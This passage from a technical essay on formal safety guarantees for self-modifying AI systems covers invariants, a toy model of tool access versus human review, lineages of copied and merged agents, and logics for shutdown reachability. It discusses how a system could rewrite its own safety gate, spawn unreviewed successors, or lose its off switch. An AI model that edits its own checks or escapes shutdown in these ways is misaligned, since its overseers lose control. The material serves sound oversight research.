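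Lamport observes that every invariant follows from some inductive invariant. The descendant set always qualifies as $C$, but it seldom has a description short enough to use. Finding a better class is, in Lamport's words, "a skill that can be acquired only with practice".

*Formalising CXL Cache Coherence (2024)*, a proof about hardware that keeps several copies of the same data consistent, shows how much work proving an invariant can take. The proof is a grid with a row for each part of the invariant and a column for each rule by which the system can change. Each cell shows that one rule preserves one part. Filling in these cells was most of the difficulty, while showing that the invariant held at the start and implied safety was relatively easy. Whenever a cell failed, the researchers added a condition to exclude the state that caused the failure, and then had to prove that every rule preserved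 the new condition.

Language models can help with the guessing. In *Large Lemma Miners (2025)*, a model proposes extra conditions for hardware designs and a conventional solver checks whether they complete the induction. If they do, the proof is valid even if the model is unreliable. People still have to make sure that $S$ and $T$ describe the right system.

### Computing the largest closed class

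When the states are few enough to list, nobody has to guess $C$. Start with all the safe states, then repeatedly delete every state that has a permitted change leading out of the set that remains:

$$X_0 = S, \qquad X_{k+1} = \{x \in X_k : t(x) \in X_k \text{ for every } t \in T \text{ that applies to } x\}.$$

The algorithm stops when a round deletes nothing. The remaining set is closed, since otherwise the round would have deleted something. It is also the largest closed subset of $S$, because the algorithm never deletes a state from any closed subset $D$ of $S$. The first state deleted from $D$ would need a change leading out of the current set, but that set still contains all of $D$, and every change from a state in $D$ stays in $D$. The algorithm therefore computes the set $S^*$ defined earlier, and $s$ has a trajectory guarantee exactly when it survives. If the algorithm deletes $s$,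 no choice of $C$ can establish a guarantee for it.

Now give the toy system two permitted transformations. *Upgrade* raises tool access $a$ by 1 when $a < m$. *Streamline* lowers human review $m$ by 1 whenever $m \ge 1$. The algorithm starts with the ten safe states and proceeds as follows:

| Round | States deleted | States left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 10 |
| 1 | (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) | 7 |
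| 2 | (0,1), (1,2), (2,3) | 4 |
| 3 | (0,2), (1,3) | 2 |
| 4 | (0,3) | 1 |
| 5 | none | 1 |

Only $(0, 0)$ survives, a system that just produces text and has no reviewers left to lose.

Testing only single changes can miss unsafe descendants. From $(1, 2)$, upgrading gives $(2, 2)$ and streamlining gives $(1, 1)$, both safe, so an evaluator who tried every permitted change would find nothing wrong. But an upgrade followed by streamlining gives $(2, 1)$, where tool access exceeds review. In the reverse order, the upgrade cannot happen because $a$ already equals $m$, but streamlining again would give the unsafe state $(1, 0)$.

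The rounds also show how close each state is to becoming unsafe, since $X_k$ contains exactly the states that remain safe through any $k$ permitted changes. The state $(0, 3)$ is deleted last because it takes four changes to become unsafe.

With finitely many states, the algorithm must stop, because every round except the last deletes at least one of them. With infinitely many, it may run forever. Suppose a system's risk score is never negative, is safe up to 1, and doubles with each update. The successive sets are $[0, 1]$, $[0, \tfrac12]$, $[0, \tfrac14]$ and so on. Only a score of exactly 0 stays safe forever, but no round reaches the set $\{0\}$. *The Maximal Positively Invariant Set* (Raković and Villanueva, 2017) proves that the procedure does stop for systems with polynomial dynamics if, among other conditions, every allowed starting point settles towards a stable resting point. This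 assumption is less realistic for an agent that keeps learning than for a simple controller such as a thermostat.

Stopping early is risky because the remaining states are safe for $k$ changes, but perhaps not for $k+1$. A closed class found by other means may exclude some safe systems, but it never includes a doomed one.

Real AI systems have finitely many states, but far too many to check one by one. A neural network with 8 billion weights at 16 bits each has $2^{128{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings of its weights alone. Practical checks therefore use a simplified model of the system. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, modelled only the part of an agent runtime that approves actions, issues single-use tokens for them and obeys a supervisor's commands to pause or stop. In all 291 reachable states of this model, an action goes ahead only with a token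 from an approval. Soni searched forward from the start, which is enough when there is one starting state. Working backward from unsafe states, as the deletion algorithm does, can waste effort on states that the system never reaches.

Soni also tested the checker on deliberately broken models. It caught one that let actions bypass approval and found the shortest path to the failure, which took four steps. The evidence that the model matches the running software is weaker. Soni replayed a million legal action histories through the model without a rejection, but the histories were synthetic. The proof also doesn't show that the approvals are wise, because a harmful action with a valid token satisfies the invariant.

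### Repairing the toy system

The toy system can be fixed by changing one rule so that operators may streamline only when $a < m$. An upgrade then gives $a + 1 \le m$, and streamlining gives $a \le m - 1$. Both preserve $a \le m$, so the algorithm keeps all ten safe states. The original safety condition is now an inductive invariant without strengthening.

In the repaired system, each change uses up one level of slack between review and tool access, and no change restores it. Operators who start from $(1, 2)$ can make one change and are then stuck at $(2, 2)$ or $(1, 1)$, with the same disadvantages as any frozen system. To restore slack, they could also permit changes that add review or withdraw tools, both of which preserve $a \le m$.

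### Safe whatever happens, or safe if someone chooses well

The deletion algorithm assumes that any permitted change might occur, which is right when customers, attackers or the system itself choose the changes. If a trusted operator chooses them all, it may be enough to show that some safe course exists. Control theorists have a name for the safe set in each case. *Invariance Kernels of Single-Input Planar Nonlinear Systems* (Maggiore, Rawn and Lehn, 2012) defines the *invariance kernel* of a set as its largest subset that no course starting inside it can leave. The *viability kernel* is the largest subset where every state has at least one course that stays inside forever.

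Under the original rules of the toy system, the invariance kernel of $S$ contains only $(0, 0)$. The viability kernel depends on whether the operator may do nothing. If so, it contains all ten safe states, since the operator can leave the system in whichever one it starts in.

Suppose instead that the operator must make a change whenever one is possible, perhaps because management wants either a better product or a smaller payroll every quarter. The viability kernel then shrinks to the four states with $a = 0$. From these, the operator can remove reviewers one by one without ever upgrading, and stop at $(0, 0)$. From $(1, 2)$ the next change can be safe, but every sequence of changes eventually fails. *Beyond Basins of Attraction (2018)* describes similar states in physical systems, from which failure can be delayed but not prevented.

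The operator might also control only some of the changes, deciding on upgrades but unable to stop reviewers from leaving. *GenSys (2021)*, a tool for computing safe controllers, treats such problems as games and looks for the states from which the controller has a strategy that always keeps the system safe. In this version of the toy system, these are again the four states with $a = 0$, because any tool access becomes unsafe once enough reviewers have left.

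A viability claim becomes a trajectory guarantee if a gate enforces the safe choices. Without the gate, safety depends on the operator choosing well every time. Aubin et al. (2011), in *Viability and Capturability*, prove that for systems that change in discrete steps, if the gate permits at each state only the choices whose results stay in the viability kernel, every course it leaves open is safe. They call these permitted choices the *regulation map*, and show that it is the most permissive restriction that works. If the operator is allowed to do nothing, the toy system's regulation map allows every upgrade, but allows streamlining only when $a < m$. This is the repaired rule, so no more lenient gate would keep all ten states safe.

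A system can stay safe without being able to return to an earlier state. Luo and colleagues describe a criterion that Moldovan and Abbeel proposed in 2012, which requires an exploring robot to be able to return to a home state with a chosen probability. The repaired toy system fails that test as soon as anything changes, because it cannot lower $a$ or raise $m$.

### When the rules change

Adding a permitted transformation can only enlarge $\mathrm{Desc}(s)$ and shrink $S^*$, so the old certificate does not automatically apply, but extending it may take little work. If the new transformation also maps $C$ into $C$, the guarantee holds for the longer list, and the proofs for the older transformations remain valid. This is a good reason to publish $C$ along with the verdict. If the new transformation maps some element of $C$ outside $C$, the developer must find another class, restrict the transformation,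 or give up the guarantee.

Certificates proved for two changes separately may not hold when both changes are permitted. If upgrading is the only permitted change, all ten safe states form a closed class. If streamlining is the only one, the four states with $a = 0$ form a closed class. The state $(0, 2)$ has a valid certificate in both cases. But with both changes permitted, one upgrade and two rounds of streamlining take it to the unsafe state $(1, 0)$. The certificates rely on different classes, and neither class is closed under the other change. If both proofs had used the same $C$, they would have combined without further work.

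Even a protective addition can destroy a guarantee. If the original rules also include *restore*, which raises review by 1 up to the maximum of 3, no state survives the algorithm. More review never makes a safe state unsafe, but $(0, 0)$ survived before only because no change applied to it. Now restoring, upgrading and streamlining lead from it to $(1, 0)$. The same addition helps an operator who has to keep making changes, increasing the number of states with a safe course from four to nine. The results differ because the operator can choose which changes to make, while the guarantee has to hold for every choice, including bad ones.

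Soni's runtime is a more encouraging case. Soni reran the checks after each of six further releases, and the original action-safety invariants held every time without revision. One release added three capabilities and needed no new invariant, probably because the new capabilities still had to act through the same approval path and so gave the system no new way to act without a token.

The list can also grow without anyone deciding to extend it. Luo and colleagues note that revising a system's training or research code can invalidate assumptions about access limits, isolated tests and budgets. If an update lets an agent write to files it couldn't write to before, changes that nobody listed become possible. They suggest protections such as restricted write access, tests that the system can't alter and an external way to stop it.

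In *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems*, Bukatin (2024) doubts that the specification can stay fixed either. He expects people and AI systems to discover and refine the right invariants as they go, and many invariants to hold only approximately. Revising the specification requires running the algorithm again, because a class that was closed and safe under the old specification may contain states that the new one forbids. Approximate invariants are harder to accommodate, because if each change can erode a property by a small amount $\varepsilon$, then $n$ changes can erode it by $n\varepsilon$, which grows without bound as the lineage grows.

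Bukatin also conjectures that gradual changes make invariants easier to maintain. Gradual changes would at least give people more time to notice a problem. But every change in the toy system moves one setting by one level, the smallest step available, and under the original rules nine of the ten safe states can still lead to an unsafe one.

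## What a certified class must be closed under

A class of states is closed only with respect to a particular list of permitted transformations, so a proof that covers updates does not cover copying, merging or building successors unless those are also on the list. A realistic list includes at least seven kinds of change. The examples below use the toy system, which is safe when tool access $a$ is at most the level of review $m$. Every system in the examples starts out safe.

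| Kind of change | How the guarantee can fail | A condition that prevents this |
|---|---|---|
| Single update | Operators give (2, 2) another tool, producing (3, 2) | Add tools only when $a < m$ |
| Sequence of updates | From (1, 2), adding a tool and cutting review are each safe, but together they produce (2, 1) | Test changes from every state in the class, not just the starting state |
| Copying | Two copies of (2, 2) share one review team, which leaves each at (2, 1) | Copy only when each copy gets the full level of review |
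| Merging | A merged system gets the tools of (3, 3) and the reviewers of (0, 0), producing (3, 0) | Keep the stricter review of the two parents |
| Creating a successor | (1, 3) launches a helper with the same tools and no reviewer, (1, 0) | Give successors no more tools and no less review than their parent |
| New environment | Forgeries improve until reviewers at level 2 catch only what level 1 used to catch, so (2, 2) is no safer than (2, 1) was | Certify the class for a stated range of environments |
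| New checker or rules | An update removes the test $a < m$ from the gate, and the next cut in review takes (2, 2) to (2, 1) | Keep the gate out of the system's reach, or treat it as part of the state |

The condition on successors resembles a recommendation in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) that "creating capabilities must not confer authority". An agent should not gain permission to use a new tool just because it wrote the tool.

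If a certified class is exactly closed under each update, it is also closed under any sequence of them. But when each check tolerates a little change, the changes can add up, so sequences need a separate proof. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) reports an experiment that applied four updates in a row, on medicine, law, policy and individual facts, to a Qwen model and a Llama model. Each update had a declared set of queries it was supposed to affect. After four ordinary updates, drift from the original model on queries outside all the declared sets reached 19.0% for Qwen and 41.1% for Llama. With "anchored" updates, which limit such side effects, it was 4.3% and 5.8%.

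The paper also proves that certificates for single updates combine into a bound for the whole sequence. For the anchored updates, the combined bounds were 12.0% and 17.6%, about three times the measured drift. The anchoring made the factual update less effective. The bounds limit only how much behaviour changes, so a model could stay within them and still become dangerous on a few queries.

### When the environment changes

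An environment can change while the system stays the same. Engineers handle this by proving safety for a set $W$ of possible disturbances, so the proof already covers any change within $W$. For a change outside $W$, *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) recommends enlarging the set to $W' = W + \Delta W$, recalculating which states the system can reach, and checking that they remain separated from the unsafe ones.

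Sometimes most of the old proof can be reused. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) considers a system that meets a new obstacle after deployment. The original proof uses a barrier certificate, a function whose values separate the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. The method constructs a new function for the region the obstacle affects and keeps the old one everywhere else. If the two fit together at the boundary, they prove safety for the whole space, and engineers can repeat the repair when another obstacle appears.

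These methods need a mathematical model of the environment, which nobody has for the requests that people send to a language model. A statistical guarantee can rest on weaker assumptions. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. Its validation rule adopts an edit only if tests support a positive gain in average reward. With high probability, the guaranteed gains add up over any number of adopted edits, provided the reward and the mix of user tasks stay fixed. If the mix changes, the guaranteed total shrinks by the accumulated change, so enough change can cancel the guarantee even if every edit was good. The guarantee also covers only average reward, which can rise while the agent becomes harmful on rare tasks.

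### A large class or freedom to make changes

A developer wants a certificate to cover many states and permit many changes, but these goals conflict because permitting another change can shrink the largest closed class but can never enlarge it.

In the repaired toy system, all ten safe states form a closed class, but only because a gate compares $a$ with $m$ before each change. Suppose instead that one team sets tool access, another sets review, and neither knows what the other has chosen. The ten states are no longer closed, because the tools team can move $(0, 1)$ to $(2, 1)$. The teams can still work independently within a smaller class. Fix a number $k$ and let

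$$C_k = \{(a, m) : a \le k \le m\}.$$

Every state in $C_k$ is safe. The tools team may choose any level up to $k$, and the review team any level from $k$ upwards, without coordinating. If two systems in $C_k$ merge, the merged system is also in $C_k$, whichever parent supplies the tools and whichever supplies the reviewers.

This freedom reduces coverage. $C_1$ and $C_2$ contain six states each, while $C_0$ and $C_3$ contain four. $C_2$ excludes $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, which are safe and need fewer reviewers. But shrinking a class doesn't always allow more changes. The class that contains only $(1, 2)$ permits no real change. $C_k$ works because it limits each setting separately.

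### Gordon's adaptive agents

*Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2000) works out which edits an agent can make to its own plan without a new safety check. Each plan is a finite automaton, a finite set of states joined by transitions that are labeled with the actions that trigger them. A plan usually leaves the agent some choice, so it allows many endless sequences of actions. Gordon calls the set of these sequences the plan's *language*. A plan has a property if every sequence in its language has it.

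The running example is a lander and two rovers on another planet. One rover, the collector, gathers samples and hands them to the other, the carrier, which takes them to the lander. An *invariance* property holds if something never happens, for example if the carrier never delivers while the lander is transmitting to Earth. A *response* property holds if one event is always eventually followed by another, for example if the lander always receives a delivery at some point after the collector hands over samples.

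Gordon calls an edit safe if every plan that has the property before the edit also has it afterwards. In other words, the class of plans with the property is closed under that edit. The results depend on the kind of property and on whether the agents follow one joint plan or each have their own:

| Edit | Invariance, one plan | Response, one plan | Either property, separate plans |
|---|---|---|---|
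| Delete or narrow a transition | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Move an action to an existing transition from the same state, or to a loop back to that state | Safe | Recheck | Recheck |
| Move an action to a new transition to another state | Recheck | Recheck | Recheck |
| Add or widen a transition | Recheck | Recheck | Recheck |

Deleting a transition, or narrowing the set of actions that trigger it, can only remove sequences from the language. If all the old sequences had the property, so do the ones that remain. This is true even of response properties, such as the requirement that a delivery follow every handover. Deleting a step between handover and delivery cannot create a sequence with an unanswered handover, because that sequence would have had to be in the old language, and the original check established that there were none.

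The argument has a loophole, because the language contains only endless sequences. If a deletion leaves the lander in a dead end, the sequences that lead there stop, so they are no longer in the language and don't count as violations, even though the samples never arrive. Gordon therefore assumes that the learner keeps every plan complete, with a next state for every possible action. The learner must also check that the edited plan still allows at least one sequence.

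Adding or widening a transition can introduce sequences that nobody has checked. If the new transition allows a forbidden action, the invariance property fails as soon as the agent can reach that transition.

Some edits move an action from one transition to another, so that an action that led from state $v_1$ to $v_2$ now leads from $v_1$ to $v_3$. Gordon's *accessibility condition* requires that if the agent could reach $v_1$ before the edit, it could also reach $v_3$. The edit then makes no state or action newly reachable, so a forbidden action that was unreachable stays unreachable. Without the condition, the edit might let the agent reach a part of the plan that the original check never had to examine.

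The accessibility condition does not protect response properties, because an edit can create an endless loop. In one of Gordon's examples, action $a$ must always eventually lead to action $d$. An edit changes $a$ so that it leaves the agent in its current state. The agent can now do $b$ once and then $a$ forever, without doing $d$.

When the agents have separate plans, the properties concern their joint behaviour. A joint state combines one state from each plan, and a joint transition requires actions that all the plans allow. Widening a transition in one plan can therefore create a new transition in the joint plan. Even telling an agent to stay in its current state can be unsafe. For example, if an edit keeps the lander transmitting at a point where it used to switch to receiving, the carrier can start delivering while the lander is still transmitting, which the invariance property forbids.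 Deleting and narrowing remain safe, and nobody has to construct the joint plan to know this.

For the other edits, Gordon wrote procedures that recheck only what the edit could have affected. The tests used three agents with 45 states each, or 91,125 joint states. After a random change to one plan, rebuilding the joint plan and rechecking an invariance property took 0.40 seconds on average, compared with less than 0.002 seconds for Gordon's procedure. For response properties, the time fell from 0.77 to 0.09 seconds.

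A specialised test for widened transitions in a joint plan cut the time to check response properties from 48 minutes to about six millionths of a second, because it examines only the widened transition. It never approves an edit that breaks the property, but in half of these cases it rejected a safe edit. An agent could try a great many alternative edits in the time one full check takes.

Gordon's result applies more naturally to a modern agent's permissions than to its weights. If software outside the model enforces the permissions, withdrawing a tool removes possible action sequences and adds none. A property that held for every permitted sequence therefore still holds, whatever the model does instead. Deleting weights from a neural network doesn't guarantee this, because the smaller network can produce outputs that the original would not have.

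### Learners that outgrow their evidence

The theorem in *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, described earlier, relates an agent's ability to learn reliably to the capacity of the family of rules it can reach. For yes-or-no rules, the paper measures capacity by the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of examples that the family can label in every possible way.

A threshold rule labels every number above some threshold "yes" and every other number "no". Threshold rules can give any single number either label, but they cannot label the smaller of two numbers "yes" and the larger "no", so the family has VC dimension 1. Rules based on the sign of a polynomial of degree at most $d$ have VC dimension $d + 1$. With degree 9, they can fit any labels on ten different numbers, even labels chosen by coin toss, so a perfect fit to ten examples is no evidence that the rule will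 work on an eleventh.

The paper describes a learner that can raise the degree of its polynomials whenever this increases its own measure of success. Its capacity stays bounded if the degree has a fixed maximum. Otherwise, the learner may keep raising the degree to fit its data until it can fit anything.

The theorem concerns every rule the agent could end up with. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the collection of all rule families that the agent's modification policy can reach, and let $G$ be their union:

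$$G = \bigcup_{H \in \mathcal{H}} H.$$

Reliable learning from any data source remains possible if and only if $\mathrm{VC}(G) \le K$ for some finite $K$.

Limiting the capacity of each family separately does not limit the capacity of their union. Suppose there are eight families, each containing a single rule, and each rule produces a different one of the eight possible labellings of three examples. Each family has VC dimension 0, since a single rule can't label an example both ways. But an agent that picks a family after seeing the data can fit any labelling of the three examples, so the union has VC dimension 3. Adding more one-rule families can raise the union's VC dimension without limit.

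If $G$ has VC dimension at most $K$, then with $m$ independent training examples, training error and true error differ by at most about $\sqrt{K/m}$, up to constants, with high probability. This holds for all the rules in $G$ at once, so it doesn't matter which modifications led the agent to its final rule. If $G$ has infinite VC dimension, then for any sample size there is a much larger set of examples that the rules in $G$ can label in every possible way. The labels in a sample from that set give no information about the other labels, so no learner can succeed on every data source.

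The paper's gate fixes its capped family of rules before anyone looks at the validation data. Suppose validation error is within $\varepsilon$ of true error for every rule in that family. The gate accepts an edit only if validation error falls by at least $2\varepsilon + \tau$. Even if validation error was $\varepsilon$ too high for the old rule and is $\varepsilon$ too low for the new one, true error has fallen by at least $\tau$, which also limits the number of edits. If true error starts at 30%, the best rule in the family has a true error of 10%, and $\tau$ is one percentage point, the gate can accept at most 20 edits.

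The trade-off between a large class and freedom to make changes therefore also has a statistical form. A larger family gives the agent more room to improve, but quadrupling the family's capacity roughly doubles $\varepsilon$, so each edit must show a larger gain unless there is more validation data.

The theorem assumes independent examples from a source that never changes, which is unrealistic for an agent whose actions influence what it sees next. It is also a worst-case result. If a self-modifying agent has unlimited capacity, no guarantee covers every data source, but the agent may still learn well. Large neural networks often generalise well even though their capacity is too high for these bounds to be useful.

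### When the system can edit its own gate

A gate protects a class only while the gate keeps working. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) considers programs that can rewrite any part of their own source code. Such a program can rewrite a safety rule in that code, as well as the evaluator that is supposed to protect the rule. The paper concludes that unconditional protection has to come from something the program cannot write to, such as separate hardware, an external runtime or an institution.

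*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* allows a second solution, in which the gate may change as long as every permitted change preserves the same limit on reachable capacity. In the toy system, this means treating the gate as part of the state and accepting new versions of the gate only if they still block cuts to review when $a = m$. Something must then check the new versions, and the same question arises about that checker. The paper acknowledges this regress and does not claim to solve it.

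An external gate avoids the regress inside the system, but its maintainers can still change it. The class must therefore be closed under the changes they are allowed to make, including emergency exceptions.

There is little experimental evidence about systems that change how they modify themselves. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) studied safety failures in self-improving agents, but kept the editor and the editing procedure fixed to isolate changes in the program being edited. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists as an open problem the question of when requirements that hold for single updates still hold after updates are combined and the updater itself is revised. It suggests looking for updates that are safe separately but conflict through shared memory, permissions or evaluation data.

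### Keeping invariants from one release to the next

Soni's runtime, whose action-safety invariants held through six releases, is meant to keep the system from altering the gate that its changes must pass. In the original version, the part that proposes improvements writes in a restricted language that can express only policy rules, such as thresholds and blocked categories. The language has no terms for the tests, the limits on learning or the checker, so a proposal cannot alter them. Proposals that make the policy stricter can take effect automatically after passing the tests, while those that loosen it need a person's approval. In one demonstration, the system lowered its threshold for notifying someone from a risk score of 0.80 to 0.59 without a human decision.

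This rule resembles Gordon's distinction between narrowing and adding. But making one rule stricter does not always narrow what the whole system can do. In the toy system, adding reviewers also made new upgrades possible, which is how the *restore* operation broke the guarantee. Automatic tightening is safe only if it doesn't cause another rule to permit more.

As the runtime gained capabilities, Soni added new invariants. One requires that deleting a record from memory also deletes everything derived from it. Soni checked this and three other memory invariants in all 273 reachable states of a small model. A later release let the system improve its capabilities as well as its policy. Its gate accepts a change only if verified performance strictly improves, and every accepted change must be reversible in one step. Soni checked the gate's rules on all 72 possible inputs in another small model.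 The full test suite grew from 122 tests to 563.

Soni also ran the improvement loop on a real language model, and its accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20% to 70%. The gate rejected one candidate that only made the model more confident and another that made it less accurate. This is evidence that the gate can distinguish real gains from apparent ones, but it comes from a single run.

Soni discloses the main assumptions. The models are small and leave out the learned components, including the one that scores how risky an action is. Soni designed and ran all the tests, and outside checks were planned but not yet done. Because memory and self-improvement are modeled separately, a failure that arises only from their interaction might not appear in either model.

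Soni's exhaustive checks establish true invariants within each small model. Soni rechecked the invariants successfully at each release but did not prove that every permitted release preserves them. A seventh release would therefore need its own check before anyone could rely on the old guarantee.

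## Guarantees over branching lineages

Soni's releases form a line because each version replaced the one before it. But a coding agent that copies itself to work in parallel has several current versions at once, so "the next version" no longer refers to a single system. One copy may shut down while another keeps learning.

If systems only split, the lineage is a tree in which every descendant has one parent. Merging gives some descendants several parents, so the lineage becomes a more general graph. The graph has no cycles, because parents exist before their children, but it can contain far more lines of descent than systems. Suppose an agent splits into two copies, the copies merge, and the merged agent repeats the process, for 20 rounds in total. The lineage contains 61 systems, but $2^{20}$ lines of descent, more than a million, lead to the last one. Auditors who examined each line separately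 would mostly be repeating work.

### Logics for paths and trees

Temporal logics are formal languages for describing how things change over time. They start from a set of states, arrows for the permitted changes, and labels such as *safe* or *checked* for what is true in each state. A *path* follows the arrows from a system to one of its direct descendants, then to one of that descendant's, and so on forever. If a system stops changing, the path repeats its last state.

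*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) describes one path at a time. Its main operators are:

- $\mathrm{G}\,p$: $p$ holds in every state on the path.
- $\mathrm{F}\,p$: $p$ holds in at least one state on the path.
- $\mathrm{X}\,p$: $p$ holds in the next state.
- $p\,\mathrm{U}\,q$: $q$ holds at some point, and $p$ holds in every state before it.

A system satisfies an LTL formula if every path from its starting state does.

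*Computation tree logic* (CTL) is a branching-time logic from the early 1980s. Emerson and Halpern (1985), in *Decision Procedures and Expressiveness in the Temporal Logic of Branching Time*, describe it as an earlier branching-time logic with "until" added. A CTL formula is true or false of a state, so it can concern all the futures open from there. Each operator comes with a quantifier over paths: $\mathrm{A}$ means "on every path from here" and $\mathrm{E}$ means "on at least one path from here". CTL can express four guarantees about a lineage:

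| Guarantee | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Safe everywhere | $\mathrm{AG}\,\mathit{safe}$ | Every descendant on every branch is safe |
| One safe branch | $\mathrm{EG}\,\mathit{safe}$ | At least one branch stays safe forever |
| Shutdown in reach | $\mathrm{AG}\,\mathrm{EF}\,\mathit{off}$ | From every descendant, some sequence of permitted changes leads to a safe shutdown |
| Recurring checks | $\mathrm{AG}\,\mathrm{AF}\,\mathit{checked}$ | Every branch keeps returning to a checked state |

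"Safe everywhere" is the trajectory guarantee, and the states that satisfy it form the invariance kernel $S^*$. The states that satisfy the weaker guarantee, "one safe branch", form the viability kernel. The weaker guarantee can be enough when a trusted operator picks the branch, but not when the branches are copies running at the same time, because one safe copy doesn't make the others safe.

"Shutdown in reach" requires only that a route to shutdown exists. Someone still has to take that route, and it may pass through unsafe states. The formula $\mathrm{AG}\,\mathrm{E}[\mathit{safe}\,\mathrm{U}\,\mathit{off}]$ requires a safe route. "Recurring checks" sets no deadline, so a branch could go through a million changes between checks. None of the four depends on how likely a branch is.

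The toy system shows how these guarantees differ. The system is *off* when it has no tools, $a = 0$. Under the repaired rules, every descendant of $(1, 2)$ is safe, but none is off, because no permitted change lowers tool access. If operators may also withdraw tools one level at a time, every descendant is still safe, and repeated withdrawals can shut the system down from any state. But operators could also alternate forever between upgrading to $(2, 2)$ and withdrawing to $(1, 2)$, so shutdown may never happen and $\mathrm{AG}\,\mathrm{AF}\,\mathit{off}$ is false.

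A computer can check any CTL formula on a finite graph. *Emergency kit for CTL* (Laroussinie, 2025) gives an algorithm that marks each state with the parts of the formula that are true there. To check $\mathrm{EF}\,\mathit{off}$, for example, it marks the shutdown states, then follows the arrows backwards to mark every state that can reach one. The running time grows in proportion to the length of the formula times the size of the graph, so in the splitting and merging example it depends on the 61 systems and not on the million lines of descent.

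### Why shutdown is not a property of single paths

Consider an agent that at every step either keeps running or shuts down for good:

```
running --> running --> running --> ...
   |           |           |
   v           v           v
  off         off         off
```

Each running state has two branches, one of which leads to *off*. Shutdown is therefore possible from every running state, even along the top path, where nobody uses it.

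If we delete every arrow to *off*, nobody can shut the agent down any more. The one remaining path, on which the agent runs forever, also existed before the deletion, so every path of the new agent still meets any requirement that every path of the original met. But shutdown was in reach before the deletion and is not after it. Therefore no LTL formula or other test that checks paths one at a time can express "shutdown in reach". The argument comes from lecture slides by the computer scientist Mike Gordon (not the Gordon who wrote *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*).

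Laroussinie gives an example in which even the full set of paths is not enough. Suppose the agent above has its arrows to *off* restored, and a second agent has a third option, to continue as a version with no off switch. If the logs record only "running" and "off", both agents can produce exactly the same logs, because each either runs forever or runs for a while and then stays off. Yet the first agent can always reach *off*, while the second can lose that option at any step. To tell them apart, auditors need a record of which options were open at each point, as well as what happened. Tripakis (2019), in *Temporal logic, CTL*, makes the same point about the requirement that a system can recover from any fault, which nobody can judge from a single run.

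CTL, in turn, cannot express some properties that LTL can. Suppose an agent is safe now and may migrate once, at any time. It is briefly unsafe during the migration and safe forever afterward. Every path is eventually safe for good, which LTL writes as $\mathrm{F}\,\mathrm{G}\,\mathit{safe}$. The natural CTL translation, $\mathrm{AF}\,\mathrm{AG}\,\mathit{safe}$, is false here, because an agent that keeps postponing the migration never reaches a point where all its possible futures are safe. Mike Gordon notes that no other CTL formula expresses the LTL property either. A larger logic, CTL*, contains both LTL and CTL.

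### What watching a lineage can reveal

Lamport distinguished *safety* properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens, from *liveness* properties, which require that something good eventually happens. On a single path, a safety violation shows up after finitely many steps, and nothing later can undo it. No finite number of steps can show that a liveness property has been violated, because the good event might still happen.

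Manolios and Trefler (2001), in *Safety and Liveness in Branching Time*, extended the distinction between safety and liveness to trees. The part of a tree that an observer has seen rules out a property if no continuation of that part would satisfy it. A property is *universally safe* if every tree that violates it has a part of finite depth that rules it out. It is *existentially safe* if every tree that violates it has a part that rules it out and leaves at least one branch unfinished, though the observer may have to follow other branches forever. A property is *universally live* if no part of finite depth can rule it out.

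The property "safe everywhere" is universally safe, since one unsafe descendant refutes it. "One safe branch" is existentially safe, and refuting it takes more evidence because every branch has to become unsafe. A finite tree of descendants is still enough to refute it if each system has only finitely many possible direct descendants.

The other two guarantees are universally live. However many changes have happened, each of the newest descendants might still lead to a shutdown or a check. A monitor that only watches the lineage grow can therefore never establish that either guarantee has failed. *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness* (Manolios and Trefler, 2003) also proves that every branching-time property combines a universally safe part with a universally live part. For the requirement that every descendant be safe and able to reach shutdown, the safe part is that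 every descendant is safe. A monitor can detect violations of that part, but the live part needs a proof based on the rules.

Such a proof usually relies on a quantity that cannot fall forever. One can prove that shutdown is reachable from every state in a closed class $C$ by assigning each state a whole number $d$ that is 0 only at shutdown, and showing that from every other state some permitted change lowers $d$. In the toy system with withdrawals, $d = a$ works. For a proof that checks keep recurring, *every* permitted change would have to lower the number until the next check, which is much harder to arrange.

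A deadline makes recurring checks easier to enforce. A gate can count the changes since the last check and block any change that would take the count above $k$. The bound on the count is then an ordinary invariant. This bound doesn't ensure that a check ever happens, because a branch can stop changing and keep running unchecked. Ensuring a check requires a time limit as well.

### Requirements on several branches at once

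Suppose each live agent in a lineage has a cryptographic key that identifies it to a bank, and no two live agents may hold the same key. Verifying this rule requires comparing branches, because if a copy inherits its parent's key, each agent's history looks normal on its own.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009) supply the general theory in *Hyperproperties*. They represent a run of a system as a *trace*, a sequence of states. A *trace property* is a set of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it if all its traces belong to the set. A *hyperproperty* is a set of acceptable sets of traces, so whether one trace is acceptable can depend on which others exist. An example is the requirement that the average response time over all runs stay below one second, which allows a slow run if there are enough fast ones.

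To apply this to keys, treat each line of descent in a lineage as a trace, with one state for each tick of a shared clock. LTL and CTL consider only one path at a time, but *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) introduced extensions, HyperLTL and HyperCTL*, that quantify over several paths together. In HyperLTL the requirement is

$$\forall \pi\,\forall \pi'\;\; \mathrm{G}\bigl(\mathit{live}_{\pi} \wedge \mathit{live}_{\pi'} \wedge \mathit{id}_{\pi} \neq \mathit{id}_{\pi'} \;\rightarrow\; \mathit{key}_{\pi} \neq \mathit{key}_{\pi'}\bigr).$$

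In words, whenever two lines of descent pass through different live agents, those agents hold different keys. The formula needs the identifiers because two lines of descent can pass through the same merged agent, in which case the keys are the same.

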